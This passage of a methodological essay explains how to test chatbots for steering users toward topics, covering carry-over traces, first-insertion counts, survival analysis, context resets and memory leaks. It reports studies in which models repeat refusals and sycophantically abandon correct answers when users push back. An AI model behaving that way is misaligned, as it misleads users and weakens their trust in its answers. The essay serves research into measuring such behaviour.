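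A rising rate is more ambiguous, because a conversation can drift towards a topic for other reasons. Heckman describes urns in which someone randomly replaces some of the balls after each draw, regardless of the colour drawn. Past draws then help to predict the next one, and recent draws help more than old ones, although no draw affects any other. Similarly, a chat about moving house might turn to sleepless nights for several turns, and the chatbot might mention meditation in a few of them because it is relevant to sleep. Using a separate baseline for each conversation would not remove this clustering. To distinguish it from self-priming, a tester can cut the chatbot's first mention, resend the same user messages and see whether the later mentions still appear.

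### Carry-over in three open models and two closed ones

Simhi and colleagues measured carry-over in several ways in their study of question runs, so it is a good test of how much these differences matter. They treated each conversation as a chain with two states, based on whether the model's latest reply showed a certain behaviour. From the transcripts, they estimated the chance that the behaviour would continue once present and the chance that it would stay absent once absent. The sum of these two chances is the *trace* of the chain. If the next reply does not depend on the previous one, the trace is 1. The carry-over is the amount above 1, so a trace of 1.31 means a carry-over of 31 percentage points.

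The tax and stress mixture has a trace of 1.16. The trace therefore measures persistence, and a high value does not show that one reply caused the next.

Simhi and colleagues tested three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on six sets of questions. Two sets measured false answers, two measured refusals, and two measured sycophancy, here meaning going along with a user who doubted a correct answer or insisted on a wrong one. For each model and question set, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns. They ordered the questions by starting from a random one and repeatedly moving to the most similar unused one. The models always output the most probable next token rather than sampling at random. The researchers identified the behaviours by searching for key phrases, which mislabelled 6.5% of the 900 replies checked by hand.

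The average trace was 1.31, and for refusals it reached nearly 1.6. To separate the effect of the previous reply from the effect of similar questions, Simhi and colleagues also held the question fixed and compared what the model did after a reply that had the behaviour with what it did after one that did not. They did not report traces for this check, but adding the two chances for each question set gives the last column below.

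| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions together | Questions shuffled | Question held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a correct answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

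(The labels for the two chances seem to have been swapped in the published results of the fixed-question check, but this does not affect their sum.)

When the question is the same, the carry-over for refusals falls from 57 percentage points to 17 on one set and from 59 to 5 on the other. This fits the explanation that similar questions caused most of the persistence. The carry-over for sycophancy falls less, and it hardly changes when the user insists on a wrong answer. Simhi and colleagues describe the check as consistent with their main results. The effect does go in the same direction, but for refusals it is much smaller.

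The check is limited because it used only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the other columns average three models. For refusals, the reported spread between the models was only about 0.1, so the choice of model probably does not explain the drop, but the choice of questions might. Simhi and colleagues cut the pool from 5,000 questions to 200, keeping only those that had appeared at least once after each kind of reply. These questions may be more or less sensitive to the conversation than a typical question. The researchers also observed the previous reply rather than setting it, so the conversations may have differed in other ways. They say their work does not strictly demonstrate causation.

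Llama's answers to repeated questions are better evidence that something in the conversation matters. When the same question came up in more than one conversation, the model sometimes gave both kinds of answer. In conversations that grouped similar questions, this happened for between 9% and 33% of repeated questions, depending on the question set. Since the model always chose the most probable token, the earlier text must have caused the difference. But that text included the user's questions as well as the model's replies, so this result does not isolate self-priming either.

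Two closed models from 2025 gave results broadly similar to those of the open models. Across the four question sets on false answers and sycophancy, the average trace was 1.11 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1.13 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.18 for the open models. Both closed models had their highest trace when the user doubted a correct answer (1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Opus 4.5). Simhi and colleagues left out refusals because filters outside the models could have blocked some of the questions, so these averages cannot be compared directly with the overall 1.31, which includes refusals. They also did not run the fixed-question check on either closed model, so we do not know how much of this carry-over would remain under that check.

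The study is less informative about how a behaviour starts, because each conversation opened with an example written by the researchers. For refusals, the example was itself a refusal. The models therefore never began with a clean context, which a tester needs to measure a first insertion. Steering could also carry over more or less strongly than refusal, because it introduces something the user has not asked about, while a refusal answers the user's question.

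### Turns, conversations and people

The choice of what to count can change a result as much as self-priming does. In the donated ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues analysed, users followed a direction proposed by the model in 18.3% of turns but in 30.1% of conversations. The second figure is higher because a conversation counted if it had even one such turn.

The conversations averaged six turns. If every conversation had exactly six turns, and each turn independently had an 18.3% chance of containing a followed suggestion, about 70% of conversations would have contained at least one. The actual share was less than half of that, so the followed suggestions must have been concentrated in a minority of conversations. This is partly because a few very long conversations contain a large share of all the turns. The rest of the concentration could come from the user's habits, the subject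 or the model's earlier suggestions, but we can't tell which from the totals.

Karnam and colleagues also tracked the share of participants who had followed a suggestion in at least one conversation in a given month. This share rises with use, and among heavy users it soon approaches 100% whatever the model does. The average participant had about 2,750 turns over 714 days, or roughly 117 a month. Even if people followed suggestions in only 1% of turns, about 69% of those with 117 turns a month would do so at least once that month. The researchers avoided this problem by also calculating the percentage of turns in which each participant followed a suggestion, then averaging those percentages. This also keeps the heaviest users from dominating the result.

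Conversation length also complicates comparisons over time. The share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion rose from about 11% before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 to almost 50% afterwards. Conversations that involved steering also became longer, so each had more chances to contain a followed suggestion. The share of turns with a followed suggestion rose too, so length doesn't fully explain the increase. Karnam and colleagues suggest that successful steering leads to longer conversations. That may be true, but longer conversations would be more likely to contain a followed suggestion even if steering didn't lengthen them.

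We can also learn less about people in general from these data than the total of about 825,000 turns suggests, because only 300 people donated them. For illustration, if turns from the same person had an intraclass correlation of only 0.05, the full set would provide as much information as about 6,000 independent turns, and collecting more from the same people would add almost nothing.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a published result with a similar gap. Anthropic reported that its older model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. We can use this to estimate the share of prompts that lead to such a response, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. We can't use it to estimate the share of responses that were harmful, because the model could answer the same prompt differently each time. On one of the four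 prompts, only about half of the sampled responses had the problem. Likewise, we can't tell how many mentions a user will see from the share of conversations in a steering test that contain a mention.

The right unit depends on the claim. Mentions per conversation measure exposure, while the share of people affected measures reach. For a claim that the model tends to raise a topic unprompted, the share of conversations in which it is the first to mention the topic is a much better measure, provided the conversations are of similar length.

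Some testers measure how much each reply resembles earlier ones instead of counting mentions, but these scores also depend on the conversation's length. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used two such scores in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a study of adjusting models' internal activations. One was the share of sentences that closely resembled any sentence from an earlier turn, and the other was the share of four-token sequences that had already appeared. The researchers note that both scores naturally rise as the conversation grows, because there is more earlier text to match.

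The rise can be large. Suppose each new sentence has a 0.2% chance of resembling any given earlier sentence by coincidence, and each reply has ten sentences. In the second reply, about 2% of sentences would match an earlier one. By the twentieth, about 32% would, even though the model had not become more repetitive. Herbster and colleagues therefore reported the scores of unadjusted models alongside those of the adjusted ones. The equivalent for a steering test is to compare replies at the same turn in conversations of similar length, and to run the same test on a placebo topic, one the model is not suspected of favouring.

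## Counting only the first insertion

Self-priming can't explain a chatbot's first mention of a topic, because the context contains no earlier mention. The simplest control is therefore to count only that first mention. In the house-moving chat, a tester would record an insertion in turn six and ignore the other four mentions. This requires only transcripts and some rules for reading them, not access to the model's internals.

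### Rules for labelling

The tester should write the rules before reading any transcripts. A topic chosen because it came up often in those transcripts will tend to look more common than it is. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that a safety researcher asked OpenAI to add "goblin" and "gremlin" to an investigation of ChatGPT's verbal tics. The company found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. Adding words by request is a sensible way to investigate a habit somebody has already spotted, but if reading transcripts suggested the topic, the tester should measure it in new transcripts.

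The first rule defines what counts as the topic. For meditation, a tester might include "mindfulness" and guided breathing but exclude yoga and advice to take a break. A word list helps find candidates, but somebody still has to judge each one. Northeastern University (2026) reports that ChatGPT also began mentioning ogres, trolls, raccoons and pigeons, while OpenAI considered most of its references to frogs legitimate.

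The second rule defines what is relevant to the user's request. According to Android Authority, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins and certain other creatures unless they were strictly relevant to the query. A steering test needs a similar rule, and the labeller should apply it to the user's message before seeing the reply, because almost any suggestion can seem relevant once somebody has made it. If the user asks how to calm down the night before the move, meditation is a reasonable answer rather than evidence of steering. But the topic is then in the context, so the tester has to stop counting there too.

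Someone then labels every message and reply, preferably without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The conversation must start with the chatbot's memory of past chats switched off. A transcript that begins partway through a conversation is no use, because the topic may have come up earlier.

The labeller is often another language model, and its false alarms matter a great deal when mentions are rare. If it wrongly flags 1% of replies that don't mention meditation, a chatbot that never mentions meditation will appear to have a hazard of 1%, and 18% of its 20-turn conversations will appear to contain an insertion. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

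*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that uses the labeller's sensitivity (the share of real mentions it flags) and its specificity (the share of clean replies it passes):

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% flags 2.78% of replies, the true share is 2%. The tester has to estimate both rates from replies checked by hand, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected figures can become unstable when few replies are checked. For example, a labeller that wrongly flags 1% of clean replies would make no mistakes in more than a third of samples of 100 clean replies. For first insertions, it is easier to have a person read the first flagged reply in each conversation and move on to the next flagged one if it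 is a false alarm. This removes the false alarms, but the person still won't see insertions that the labeller missed.

After labeling, the tester finds the first mention by either party, notes who made it and in which turn, and excludes everything after it from the score. The user's message comes first in each turn, so if both parties first mention meditation in turn four, the user raised it.

The later mentions are still worth keeping as a measure of exposure. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), which tests whether models give in to users, similarly reports the turn in which a model first reverses its position separately from the total number of reversals.

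### Hazard and survival in ten conversations

Medical researchers have the same kind of data when they study how long patients go without a relapse, and *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) introduces their methods. To estimate the hazard for a turn, a tester divides the number of first insertions in that turn by the number of conversations still at risk, meaning those in which nobody has raised the topic before the chatbot replies.

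Here are ten invented conversations of six turns each, in which all the chatbot's first mentions were irrelevant to the request:

| Conversation | First mention of meditation | Turns at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot, turn 3 | 3 |
| 2 | None | 6 |
| 3 | User, turn 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Chatbot, turn 2 | 2 |
| 5 | None | 6 |
| 6 | User, turn 3 | 2 |
| 7 | None | 6 |
| 8 | Chatbot, turn 5 | 5 |
| 9 | User, turn 4 | 3 |
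| 10 | None | 6 |

Grouping them by turn gives the hazards:

| Turn | Conversations at risk | First insertions | Hazard | Estimated share with no insertion so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

The last column is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, the standard way to estimate what share of cases reach a given time without the event. It multiplies together the chances of getting through each turn so far:

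*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the hazard in turn *t*. By turn six, the estimate is 0.90 × 0.875 × 0.80, or 0.63, so the chatbot has an estimated 37% chance of raising meditation within six turns if the user doesn't.

Simpler calculations give different answers. The chatbot raised meditation first in three of the ten conversations, or 30%, but in three others the user mentioned it before the chatbot had a full chance to. Leaving out the conversations where the user raised it first gives three in seven, or 43%, but discards eight turns in which the chatbot could have mentioned meditation and didn't. The Kaplan–Meier estimate includes those turns.

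With only ten conversations, all of these figures are very rough. The usual 95% interval around the 37% runs from about 2% to 72%.

### When the user raises the topic first

*Censoring* means that observation stops before the event has happened. The tester censors the four conversations that end after turn six without a mention, because the chatbot might have raised meditation in turn seven. The tester also censors a conversation when the user raises the topic, because any later mention by the chatbot could be a response to the user. The turns before censoring still count, because the chatbot had a clean context and did not mention meditation.

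The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the censored conversations would otherwise have gone on like the rest. Clark and colleagues explain that the method is not valid if censoring is related to what would have happened next. This will often be the case in a steering test, because the chatbot is likely to have suggested meditation in the same conversations where users think of it themselves.

If the earlier mixture of stress and tax conversations had a hazard of 10% in the first kind and 1% in the second, and users never mentioned meditation, the chatbot would raise it within 20 turns in 53% of conversations overall. If users who talk about stress also had a 10% chance per turn of bringing it up themselves, censoring would remove many of the conversations in which the chatbot was most likely to raise it, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate for the whole set would drop to 40%. Estimating the two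 kinds separately and averaging the results would bring it back to 53%. The estimate for the whole set would be too high if users mostly raised the topic in conversations where the chatbot was unlikely to.

Many medical statisticians would object to censoring here and call the user's mention a *competing event*, one that prevents the event being studied. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) gives an example from stem-cell transplants in which the five-year chance of relapse was 51.5% when researchers censored patients who died, and 31.6% when they treated death as a competing event. The lower figure is the right one for patients, because a patient who has died can't relapse.

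For chatbots, the right method depends on the question. A tester who wants to know how often the chatbot raises the topic before these particular users do should treat the user's mention as a competing event, which gives 30% in the table. A tester who wants to measure the chatbot's own tendency needs to know what it would do if users never raised the topic. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that researchers have read the Kaplan–Meier figure as the chance of an event in an ideal world without competing events.

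That reading requires the two events to be independent, an assumption that *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls untestable. A tester can avoid any assumption about censoring by writing user messages that never mention meditation, whereas doctors can't observe a world in which patients never die. If those conversations all have the same length, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is the share that contain an insertion.

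### Two studies that stop at the first event

Researchers have already analysed conversations with language models in this way, though the two studies below did not measure topics.

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied how long models stick to a correct answer under pressure. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept only the conversations in which the first answer was right. They then challenged the answer in up to eight follow-up messages, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming expertise. They treated the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations that got through all eight rounds. The dataset had 36,951 turns. In a test set of 140 conversations, the models gave a wrong answer in 88, on average in round 5.7. A constant hazard of about 12% per round would produce the same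 share of failures.

The hazard rose sharply when a user's message differed a lot in meaning from the previous one. But a higher total of these differences over a conversation seemed to protect the model, because it was associated with a longer time to the first error. Li and colleagues say that this is not a statistical artefact and suggest that models adapt as the conversation changes. I am not convinced, because the total can only grow while a conversation continues, so longer conversations will tend to have higher totals whatever makes them last. Alligon and colleagues describe the same problem in a study that found Oscar-winning actors lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers. The winners had to live long enough to win, and the difference was no longer significant in a reanalysis. In a steering test, the number of times the user says "thanks" could seem to protect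 against insertions for the same reason.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent chose to wait or eat, and eating ended the run. The researchers ran 84,540 trials with eight models. They varied the agent's persona, whether it could see what other agents chose, and whether it had to question itself before choosing.

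Agents ate the marshmallow in 17.6% of trials, including 6.2% in which they ate it at the first step. The average hazard over the other 19 steps was therefore only about 0.7%. A turn-by-turn hazard is more informative than a single average for all 20 steps, which would be about 1% and describe neither the first step nor the later ones well. The timing also differed between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 mostly ate the marshmallow early, and Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had both early and late peaks.

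Bogdanov and colleagues compared conditions with a logistic regression that had one row for every step at which an agent was still waiting. It estimated the chance of eating at that step from the step number, the model and the conditions. The odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for agents with a child persona as for those with an adult persona. Seeing other agents' choices made no clear difference. A tester could use the same regression to compare chatbots while adjusting for the type of request.

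Both events are easier to identify than a mention of a topic. The agents had to say "I eat the marshmallow", and each question in the other study had a known answer. Clark and colleagues advise choosing an event that nobody can misclassify, and a mention of meditation doesn't come close to meeting that standard. Neither study had an equivalent of censoring when the user raises the topic. Two of the eight follow-ups used by Li and colleagues proposed a particular wrong answer, which in a steering test would count as the user going first. So the studies are useful models for the analysis, but a tester can't take an expected hazard from them.

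### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose one chatbot has a hazard of 2% and another 1%. Over 20 turns, 33% of the first chatbot's conversations and 18% of the second's will contain an insertion. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 130 conversations with each. The standard formula for the number per group is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

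Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

Shorter conversations work about as well for the same total number of turns. With ten turns each, the tester needs about 243 conversations per chatbot, which is 2,430 turns compared with 2,600. Rarer topics require many more conversations. If the hazards were 0.2% and 0.1%, the test would take nearly 1,200 conversations of 20 turns per chatbot. Finding no insertions in 130 conversations doesn't prove that the hazard is zero, because the true share of conversations with an insertion could still be as high as 2.3% (one-sided 95% limit).

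In the earlier worked example, counting all mentions ranked the chatbot with the 2% hazard above the one with the 4% hazard, because the 2% chatbot repeated itself. Counting only first insertions ranks them correctly, at 33% and 56% of conversations, and about 72 conversations with each chatbot would be enough to detect the difference.

These numbers hold only if the conversations are independent. If a tester writes ten scripts and runs each one 13 times, conversations from the same script will resemble one another. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the 130 conversations would give only as much information as about 38 independent ones. Writing more scripts and running each one fewer times is better.

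### How the count can go wrong

The first insertion a tester counts may not be the chatbot's first mention of the topic. Suppose the chatbot recommends breathing exercises in turn four and meditation in turn six, and the tester's topic boundary excludes breathing exercises. The insertion in turn six then looks spontaneous, although the earlier recommendation may have primed it. One sign of such priming is that related words appear more often just before insertions than at the same point in other conversations. The tester can also repeat the analysis with a broader boundary and see how many insertions move to an earlier turn. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on safety failures in *SaFeR-Steer*. They defined a failure as the first turn with a safety score below a threshold, then checked that their result held at other thresholds.

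Labels can also miss the topic when the chatbot doesn't name it. A chatbot might tell the user to "sit still for ten minutes and watch your thoughts come and go", which describes meditation without using the word. If the labeller overlooks this, it will record a later and possibly self-primed mention as the first insertion. Wording in the later mention that assumes the topic is familiar, such as "another session", can reveal the mistake. A person should also read a random sample of the conversations labelled as having no mention.

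A third problem is that the overall hazard can fall over time even though the chatbot's behaviour hasn't changed. In the mixture of stress and tax conversations, with users who never raise the topic, it falls from 5.5% in the first turn to about 2.3% in the twentieth. The stress conversations drop out sooner because the chatbot mentions meditation sooner in them, so tax conversations make up a growing share of those that remain. A tester might wrongly conclude that the chatbot becomes more restrained as a chat goes on. Splitting the conversations by type would show that the hazard is flat in each. The same change in mixture may explain part of the fall after the first step in the marshmallow study, which pooled eight models and 64 combinations of conditions.

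The same process distorts comparisons between groups. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, imagine a treatment that halves every patient's hazard, in a trial where half the patients have a hidden risk factor. The treated group's hazard starts near half the other group's, but the gap then narrows for a while because more high-risk patients survive in the treated group. They suggest comparing the chance of the event by a fixed time rather than hazards. For chatbots, that would be the share of conversations with an insertion by turn 20.

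Finally, the baseline may come from a different mix of requests. Suppose two chatbots behave identically, with a 10% hazard in conversations about stress and 1% in those about tax. If 70% of the first chatbot's conversations are about stress but only 30% of the second's, the first will raise meditation in 67% of its conversations and the second in 39%. The difference disappears when the tester compares the chatbots separately on each subject. Sending both chatbots the same user messages avoids the problem, and a placebo topic helps show whether the messages prompt digressions in general.

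### After the user says no

Even a perfect count of first insertions can't detect adaptive pursuit. Suppose two chatbots each raise meditation first in 33% of conversations, and the user always declines. One chatbot drops the subject, while the other keeps returning to it with a new approach each time. Both get the same score because they differ only after the first insertion.

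## Resetting the context

A context reset removes some or all of the earlier conversation, so a tester can see whether the chatbot returns to a topic without its own earlier mentions to read. If it still recommends meditation in its eighteenth reply after every earlier mention has been removed, self-priming can't be the reason.

### Five kinds of reset

The strongest reset is to ask each test question in a new conversation. The tester writes each question so that it makes sense by itself, such as "What does a removal firm's insurance usually cover?" Starting over removes the model's earlier replies and anything the user wrote in response to them. The topic can then only come from the model or from outside the conversation, for example from saved memories or the developer's standing instructions.

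Sending the current message alone is slightly weaker, because the user wrote it after reading the model's replies and may have mentioned the topic in it. In the house-moving chat, the user's eleventh message says that meditation helped, so sending only that message still introduces meditation.

A tester can also keep just the last exchange, the previous user message and the reply to it. This removes all earlier mentions of the topic except any in that exchange. In the house-moving chat, the model would write its seventh reply with the sixth in its context, but its eighteenth without any of the four earlier mentions. A topic can still last for many turns if each reply repeats it.

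Another option is to keep all the user's messages and replace each of the model's replies with a short placeholder. The model then can't copy from its earlier replies, but any user messages that repeat the topic stay in the context. Although this removes less text than keeping only the last exchange, it controls for self-priming better if the user never mentions the topic.

The weakest reset replaces the earlier replies with summaries. This gives the model less to copy word for word, but a summary such as "Suggested packing the kitchen last and meditating to relax" keeps the topic in the context, and the user's messages usually stay too.

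### The running example with resets

The chatbot with a 2% hazard and a 30% re-mention chance averages 1.35 mentions in 20 turns. If the tester clears the context after every five turns, the 20 turns become four separate conversations. Each averages about 0.155 mentions by the earlier formula, for a total of 0.62. If the tester clears the context before every turn, every turn has a 2% chance of a mention and the average over 20 turns is 0.40.

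| Context | Mean mentions in 20 turns |
|---|---|
| Full history | 1.35 |
| Summaries that preserve half of the mentions | 0.90 |
| Cleared every ten turns | 0.88 |
| Cleared every five turns | 0.62 |
| Last exchange only | 0.54 |
| Replies blanked, no user echo | 0.40 |
| Cleared every turn | 0.40 |

Clearing the context every five turns removes about three quarters of the excess over 0.40, so even occasional resets help if self-priming lasts a long time, though they would help much less if it faded after one turn. The figure for summaries assumes that a mention has a 50% chance of getting into the summary and then stays there.

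To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.35 and 0.40, a tester needs roughly 50 conversations with the full history and 50 with a reset before every turn. The whole difference in this invented example comes from self-priming, but the history in a real chat also affects replies in other ways.

### Simulated tasks and real chats

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that a long history can harm a model's replies. It reports on more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, using tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. Scores were on average 39% lower when a simulated user revealed the details of a task over several messages than when the model got the full instructions at once.

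Most of the drop came from inconsistency. The models' scores in their better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between their better and worse runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on those answers.

Two of the conditions resemble a test of a context reset. When GPT-4o received all the pieces of a task in a single message, it averaged 90.9 out of 100 on four kinds of task. When it received them one at a time, followed by a final message restating them all, it averaged 76.6. The final message contained the full task in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have caused the 14-point difference. Laban and colleagues advise users whose chat has gone wrong to start a new one and repeat the information there.

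Later work has not settled how much of the drop comes from the model's own replies. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer, and they reduced it by rewriting users' messages as explicit instructions. Huang and colleagues blanked the model's earlier replies in 103 arithmetic problems from the Laban dataset, and accuracy partly recovered. Both explanations could be right, since a vague message can lead the model to guess wrong, and the guess then stays in the context.

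The problem also persists in models newer than those in the original study. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Chat did worse in longer conversations than in single-turn ones. Li and colleagues gave five models the same tasks in one message and over several, and found that the size of the drop depended on the task and the model. The problem may be a matter of training. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer a task spread over several messages as they would if it came in one, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

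These tasks have a correct answer, whereas most chats are more open-ended. For their main experiment, Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations of five to ten turns from public chat logs and compared full history with the four reset types that keep the user's current message. They tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models (Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). GPT-5 judged pairs of replies, shown in random order, and picked the better one or declared a tie on overall quality and on staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with 92.5% on quality and 93.75% on staying on topic.

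The table gives the number of models, out of four, for which each reduced context did about as well as the full history:

| Context | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Replies summarised in one sentence each | 3 | 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 | 4 |
| Replies blanked | 1 | 2 |
| Current message alone | 0 | 0 |

A tester can often remove most of a conversation without making the replies noticeably worse, but removing all of it does harm them. Milder resets work partly because many messages don't depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of users' messages after the first as self-contained requests. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback on something earlier, such as asking for a different programming language. The remaining 33.1% referred back without such detail, as in "And does George like it too?", which a model can't answer sensibly without the history.

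Those shares may not apply to a chat about moving house, because the researchers selected conversations containing keywords from fields such as coding, science and business. A tester who writes the user messages can avoid the problem by making each one self-contained.

The main experiment also used the replies already in the logs, so most of the earlier replies given to each model came from other chatbots. In a further test, the researchers gave each model its own earlier replies. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B then gave better answers with those replies blanked, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers with the full history.

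### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for errors and habits that carry over from earlier replies. It was flagged in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies, which came from 59 of 150 conversations (39.3%). In the largest group, with 39 cases, the model followed an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. Only six cases involved wordy reasoning or habits of style.

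One example looks a lot like a re-mention. A user asked Qwen3 for a paper on novels with child narrators, and the model included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which have adult narrators. The user then pasted in an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract of it. Qwen3 listed both books again, but left them out when its earlier replies were blanked.

The researchers told the model doing the flagging to ignore normal continuity and report only carry-over that was clearly harmful or incorrect, so the 14.3% is not an estimate of self-priming for topics. The model would probably not flag a second friendly mention of meditation, so harmless re-mentions could be much more common than the flagged cases.

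### How a topic survives a reset

Clearing a conversation does not always clear the context, because chatbots with saved memory can carry information from one chat into another. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. If a user says that meditation helped and ChatGPT saves this, every later conversation may start with meditation already in the context.

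Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* describes how Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. The chatbot then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and when he complained about a day at work. It also mentioned his attempt to lose weight when he wanted restaurant recommendations on holiday.

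Del Rosario had brought up both topics himself, so this is not evidence that the chatbot had a topic prior for divorce or dieting. But a tester who saw only one of the later chats would see the chatbot mention the divorce first and might record a first insertion. Saved memory can therefore inflate the count of first insertions as well as interfere with a reset.

Two benchmarks suggest such leaks are not rare. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions along with memories from unrelated parts of a user's life. The median model used the memories inappropriately in 53% of cases. The researchers searched for combinations that provoke this failure, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

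*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) compared the same models with and without memory. It scored replies from 0 to 100, with higher scores for avoiding unnecessary personal references. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.94 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it, depending on the memory system. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 99.56 to between 26 and 69. The systems often retrieved memories even when none were relevant, and the models then paid more attention to those memories than to the question.

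Temporary chats are a partial solution. Since 27 August 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether a temporary chat can read their memories, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports. At the time, temporary chats could not read them by default. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users now select "Personalized" or "Unpersonalized" before the first message and can't change the setting afterwards. A tester should select "Unpersonalized" each time instead of relying on the default. Under either setting, the chat creates no new memories unless the user saves it, but ChatGPT may still use some information from earlier conversations for safety reasons in rare, high-risk situations.

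Claude has a similar feature called incognito chats. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* explains that these chats are not saved to the user's chat history or Claude's memory. A test also needs a chat that does not read existing memories, and Classmethod's *Claude Secret Chat and Data Governance* says that incognito chats do not read them. In ordinary chats, Claude can search the user's past conversations. According to Anthropic, such a search appears in the chat as a tool call (a record that the model has used another piece of software), and users can turn these searches off in the settings.

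A tester can check whether information carries over between chats by telling the chatbot about an invented hobby in one chat and watching for it in later ones. A few chats without the hobby would not prove that memory is off, because ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every reply. OpenAI also warns that the list of sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it.

Sending messages through a company's programming interface gives the tester more control, because the tester can choose which earlier messages to include. If the service stores the conversation, though, the tester has to start a new one, because sending a shorter message doesn't remove the stored text. A model may also behave differently through the interface than on the company's website, where it receives different instructions.

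A topic can also survive a reset through those instructions. A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave, and the model receives it again after every reset. Pulipaka and colleagues note that chatbots commonly store memories in the system prompt. The topic may also be there because the developer wants the model to avoid it, as with OpenAI's instruction to GPT-5.5 about goblins. Comparing chatbots with different system prompts therefore won't show whether a difference comes from the models' training.

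Hidden reasoning can also carry a topic into later turns when a service sends it back to the model. If a tester deletes the text of a visible reply about meditation but leaves the reasoning that led to it, the model can still read about meditation in the reasoning. The tester should remove both, or start a new conversation if the service does not allow that.

A tester who wants to use summaries should search each one for the topic and related words before the model reads it, because some mentions may survive the summarizing. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a model to condense chat histories as conversations went on, which cut the history by up to 72% in ten-turn conversations while mostly preserving performance. They showed the condensing model examples of when to keep important user text word for word and when it could drop irrelevant turns. Such a system might drop a stray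 remark about meditation but might well keep a user's comment that meditation helped.

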